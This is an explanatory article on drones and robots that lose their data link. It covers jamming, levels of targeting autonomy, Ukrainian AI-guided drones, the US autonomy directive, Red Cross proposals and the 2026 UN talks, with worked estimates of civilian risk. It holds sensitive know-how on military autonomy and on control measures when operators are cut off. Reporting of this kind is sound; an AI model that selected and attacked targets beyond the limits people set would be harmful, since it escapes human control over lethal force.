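A filter run by the model's provider and a filter on the robot can protect the same machine. Suppose a hosted model turns a user's instruction into a plan, and an embedded model carries it out. The provider's filter can reject an instruction to poison someone, while the robot's filter keeps the arm from hitting people during permitted tasks. If the connection fails, only the robot's filter still works. A robot that accepts new spoken instructions offline would then have no check on their purpose, unless its developers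 had also fitted a content filter into its limited memory or restricted it to approved tasks until the connection returned.

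## Military drones that steer or choose targets without a data link

An armed drone with onboard guidance can reach its target after jamming cuts off its operator, but the operator can then no longer call off the attack. Ukrainian forces increasingly use such guidance to follow a target a person has selected. Analysts also describe Ukrainian drones that find their own targets within an area, though as of August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use of such weapons. UN talks ended in November 2026 without a decision to negotiate a binding treaty.

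### How jamming cuts off the operator

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio, watching video from its camera and sending commands back. A jammer transmits strong radio noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver can't pick out the signal. If the noise drowns out the commands, the pilot can neither steer nor abort. If it drowns out only the video, an abort command may still get through, but the pilot can't see a reason to send one, such as a child walking up to the target vehicle.

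Jamming can block satellite navigation as well as a drone's control signal. *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes both kinds of jamming as a main reason for developing autonomous weapons. A civilian drone that loses its control signal can fly home, but if a military drone did the same, an enemy could turn it back by jamming the signal. A drone that steers by comparing its camera images with stored examples needs neither a control signal nor satellites.

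US policy gives armed forces a similar reason to use drones that can work without a data link. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons with autonomous functions to work against enemies who take realistic countermeasures, and it lists jamming among the causes of failure.

Without video, the operator's information soon goes out of date. If the link fails 20 seconds before impact, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second can cover 32 metres before the drone hits, which may be enough to reach a vehicle that stood alone in the last image.

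### Three degrees of autonomy

A drone without a link can do three quite different things, and a person decides less in each row of the table.

| Function | What a person decides | What the software does | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding course | The route and the target | Keeps the drone on its route | The drone drifts |
| Following a selected target | Which object to attack | Tracks that object and steers towards it | The software switches to a similar object nearby |
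| Selecting a target from a class | Which type of object to attack, where and when | Searches for an object of that type and attacks it | The software mistakes a civilian object for a military one |

When a drone only holds its course, the operator can take over again once it leaves the jammed area. When it follows a selected target, a person has at least seen that target. When it selects its own target from a class of objects, it may hit an object that nobody has seen.

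The US directive's main distinction is between the last two functions. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, even if it steers itself during the final approach. It is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group but a particular model of tank does not, so a drone that may attack any tank of a given model is autonomous.

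The same hardware may be able to do both, and the distinction depends partly on how people use it. The directive also treats some missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected target will be in view when the sensor switches on. If another vehicle has driven into view by then, the missile may pick that vehicle instead and would still count as semi-autonomous.

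According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, countries have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses a definition close to the US one. The ICRC (2026) emphasises that the user of such a weapon can't determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where.

### What Ukrainian forces use

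The best-known hit rates come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank that interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. CSIS found that on-board guidance during the final approach raised the share of small drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80% and cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

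These two claims are consistent. An attacker needs an average of five to ten drones per hit at a hit rate of 10% to 20%, and fewer than 1.5 at a rate of 70% to 80%. But both claims come from people who make or use the drones, and there appears to be no independent measurement of hit rates in combat.

Such drones were rare at first. Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI functions in 2024, about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones it produced that year. CSIS reported that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield found, selected and attacked targets entirely by itself. Even in a robot-only operation near Kharkiv in December 2024, with no soldiers on the spot, people steered the ground robots by remote control.

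In September 2026 the Ukrainian government's defence-technology organisation, Brave1, claimed that the number of hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, as RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reported. The number could have risen just because soldiers launched ten times as many of these drones, without any change in the hit rate.

Brave1 and the defence ministry also tested guidance modules from seven companies under the same conditions. Each drone had to hit a moving ground target without help from the pilot. To pass, a company needed two hits in at most three attempts, and six of the seven succeeded.

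This test is better evidence than a manufacturer's own figures, though the ministry that helped run it also supports the technology. It included too few attempts to confirm a hit rate of 70% to 80%. A module that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing. If all seven modules hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would be about 6%, so at least some are probably better than that. The test also lacked the confusion of a battlefield, and it measured whether a drone could hit a given target, not whether it could tell a military target from a civilian one.

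RBC-Ukraine also describes interceptor drones that fly to an incoming attack drone on their own after an operator has selected it. The function is the same, but the target carries no people.

Evidence for the third function is weaker. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports that analysts told the BBC that Ukraine launches Hornet drones towards a rough area, where the drones identify and track military targets themselves. If this description is accurate, the drones select individual targets from a class. In October a soldier told Radio Svoboda (2026) that AI can detect a target a kilometre away that the soldier may not see. That alone doesn't establish whether the software or a person chooses the target, since software can just mark objects on a screen.

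Other accounts are more cautious. An expert told UNN that it was too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons. He expects drones to still need operators, if only to guide them to the right area before they search by themselves. But a drone that then chose its own target would already be autonomous under the US definition. ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) reported in August that neither organisation had confirmed the use of autonomous weapons in battle. By November, activists said that armed forces had used them in a few cases but not widely, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

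### Limits that people can set before launch

Once the link is gone, human control consists of decisions people made earlier. The table lists the main ones.

| Control | What people decide | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Which objects the drone may attack | A civilian object looks similar |
| Area | Where it may search | The drone misjudges its position |
| Duration | When the search must end | Civilians arrive before then |
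| Self-deactivation | When the weapon must make itself harmless | The mechanism fails and leaves a live weapon on the ground |
| Launch | Whether to attack at all | The situation changes during the flight |

The US directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. Otherwise it must break off or request further input from the operator. A drone without a link can't reach the operator, so it must break off. Its own software has to enforce these time and area limits, much as geofences and watchdog timers do in civilian machines.

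A longer search is riskier because each additional object the drone examines is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose one civilian lorry a minute passes through the search area, and the software mistakes one in 200 for a military vehicle. Unless the drone finds a real target first, it has a 5% chance of attacking a civilian lorry in a ten-minute search and a 26% chance in an hour. Searching a larger area with more traffic also increases the risk.

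To set these limits sensibly, a commander needs to know the software's error rate in similar surroundings, measured on the compressed model if the drone carries one.

### Why mistakes are hard to stop and investigate

Suppose a unit launches 50 drones with identical model weights, and an observer sees the first one attack a bus. The unit can keep further drones on the ground, but it can't recall the other 49 or send them a correction, and they may make the same mistake if they encounter a similar bus. A robotaxi operator that discovers a fault can at least order the rest of its connected fleet to stop.

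The US directive requires testers to show, before a weapon enters service, that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If a drone has no data link, a correction can help only on the next flight, and developers first have to learn what went wrong.

A drone that explodes on impact can destroy its own recording, and the jamming that cut off its operator also stops it from transmitting the recording. Wreckage, a second drone's video or witnesses may show what it hit, but not what the software had recognised or whether it had switched from one object to another. Launch records would still contain the chosen limits, which could help investigators decide whether a commander had taken too great a risk.

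Missing evidence also makes hit rates uncertain. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and observers see the end of 60 flights, 45 of them hits. The unit could report a hit rate of 75%, but depending on what happened to the other 40 drones, the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. The unobserved flights may well be the ones that faced the heaviest jamming, so their hit rate could be different.

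### The US directive

The US directive permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can include judgment before launch. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official claims that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive contradicts this by defining an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further action from an operator.

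Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. A new version needs its own approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those already approved. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, so a drone that only follows a target chosen by an operator would not need approval. The directive also exempts certain defensive weapons, but only if an operator can intervene in time to prevent unacceptable damage, which requires a data link.

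The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waivers and the directive's ambiguous terms. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the department to report any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration.

The 2023 text may no longer be current. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

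Other US plans favour more autonomy. In April the military revised its guidance on choosing targets to include the view that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The guidance also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official said in response that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and other unmanned systems is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

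### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The ICRC wants to prohibit two categories of autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. It is not asking for a ban on all of them, one of its experts told Al-Monitor (2026). JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes the first category as weapons whose effects the user can't predict, and the second as weapons that deliberately target people.

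The reasons for the second ban are partly practical. The law of war prohibits attacks on soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) warns that weapons aimed at people could endanger those protected by this rule. It adds that police might also use such weapons, although human rights law permits force only as a last resort. The ICRC objects on ethical grounds too, because the weapons reduce a human life to data for a machine to process.

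The ICRC (2026) proposes limiting the remaining weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. An ordinary lorry becomes a military objective only through its use, such as carrying ammunition, which a camera may not be able to detect. The limit could therefore affect some of the attacks on supply vehicles that analysts attribute to AI-guided drones in Ukraine. It would still allow attacks on tanks, whose crews could be killed or might be trying to surrender.

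Existing law already applies to these weapons, but the ICRC argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that new rules are necessary because states disagree about what limits existing law sets. For example, commanders in different countries might disagree about whether an hour-long search is lawful.

### Opposition to a treaty and the UN talks

In autumn 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). The vote could not start treaty talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 member countries can block a decision.

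CNA reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop the technology. The US targeting guidance gives a more specific reason, which is the fear of being slower than an enemy that uses autonomous weapons. Jamming strengthens this argument, because a country that gave up on-board target selection could be unable to use its drones wherever an enemy jammed them.

A treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that follows a target chosen by a person can look identical to one that chooses its own, and a software update may turn one into the other. Supporters can reply that rules affect what armies train for and buy even when nobody can inspect every weapon. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups argue that limits will be harder to agree on if states wait until the weapons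 are part of normal military practice.

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating binding rules. LB.ua (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stronger limits by drawing out the talks, and that the United States did not support binding rules. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, although its own forces use on-board guidance.

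Early on 21 November the members agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will also recommend what legal form it should take, so a binding protocol remains possible, though the members did not commit to one. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

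### Accuracy against the chance to abort

Supporters of on-board guidance can argue that it protects civilians because fewer drones miss, and a drone that misses can land on a house or a road. An attacker has almost six misses for every hit at a hit rate of 15%, but one miss for every three hits at 75%.

The opposing argument is that greater accuracy also makes wrong decisions more deadly. If the target turns out to be a civilian car, or people reach the target after launch, an accurate drone is more likely to kill civilians, and nobody can abort the strike.

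A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose remotely steered drones hit 15% of the time and their operators recognise and abort half of all wrongful attacks, while drones with on-board guidance hit 75% of the time and can't abort. In both cases, 0.5% of misses and every hit on a wrong target harm civilians. The hit rates lie within the ranges CSIS collected, and the other numbers are assumptions.

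| Share of attacks that would be wrongful | Harmful events per 100 correct hits: remote / on board | Harmful events per 1,000 launches: remote / on board |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9 / 2.2 | 6 / 16 |
| 5% | 5.5 / 5.4 | 8 / 39 |
| 10% | 8.5 / 11.3 | 12 / 76 |

On-board guidance causes less harm for each military target destroyed if fewer than about 5% of attacks are wrongful. Per launch, it causes more harm in every row, because more of the drones hit something. It would reduce total harm only if wrongful attacks were rare and the army launched far fewer drones, rather than using the same number to attack more targets.

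The comparison also assumes that remote operators can still see the target and abort. If jamming has already cut the link, they can't abort with or without on-board guidance. But without guidance the drone would probably have missed, and a miss in an empty field is better for civilians than an accurate strike on the wrong car. Designers can keep some of both advantages by leaving the link in place and letting an abort command override the guidance whenever it gets through.

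The published figures from Ukraine can't settle the question because they count hits, not civilian casualties. The accuracy argument is most convincing for a drone that follows a target a person selected seconds earlier, because little can change before impact. It is much weaker for a drone that searches an area for an hour, because nobody has checked its target and civilians have more time to arrive. The comparison also depends on the share of wrongful attacks, which jamming and destroyed recordings make the hardest figure to measure.
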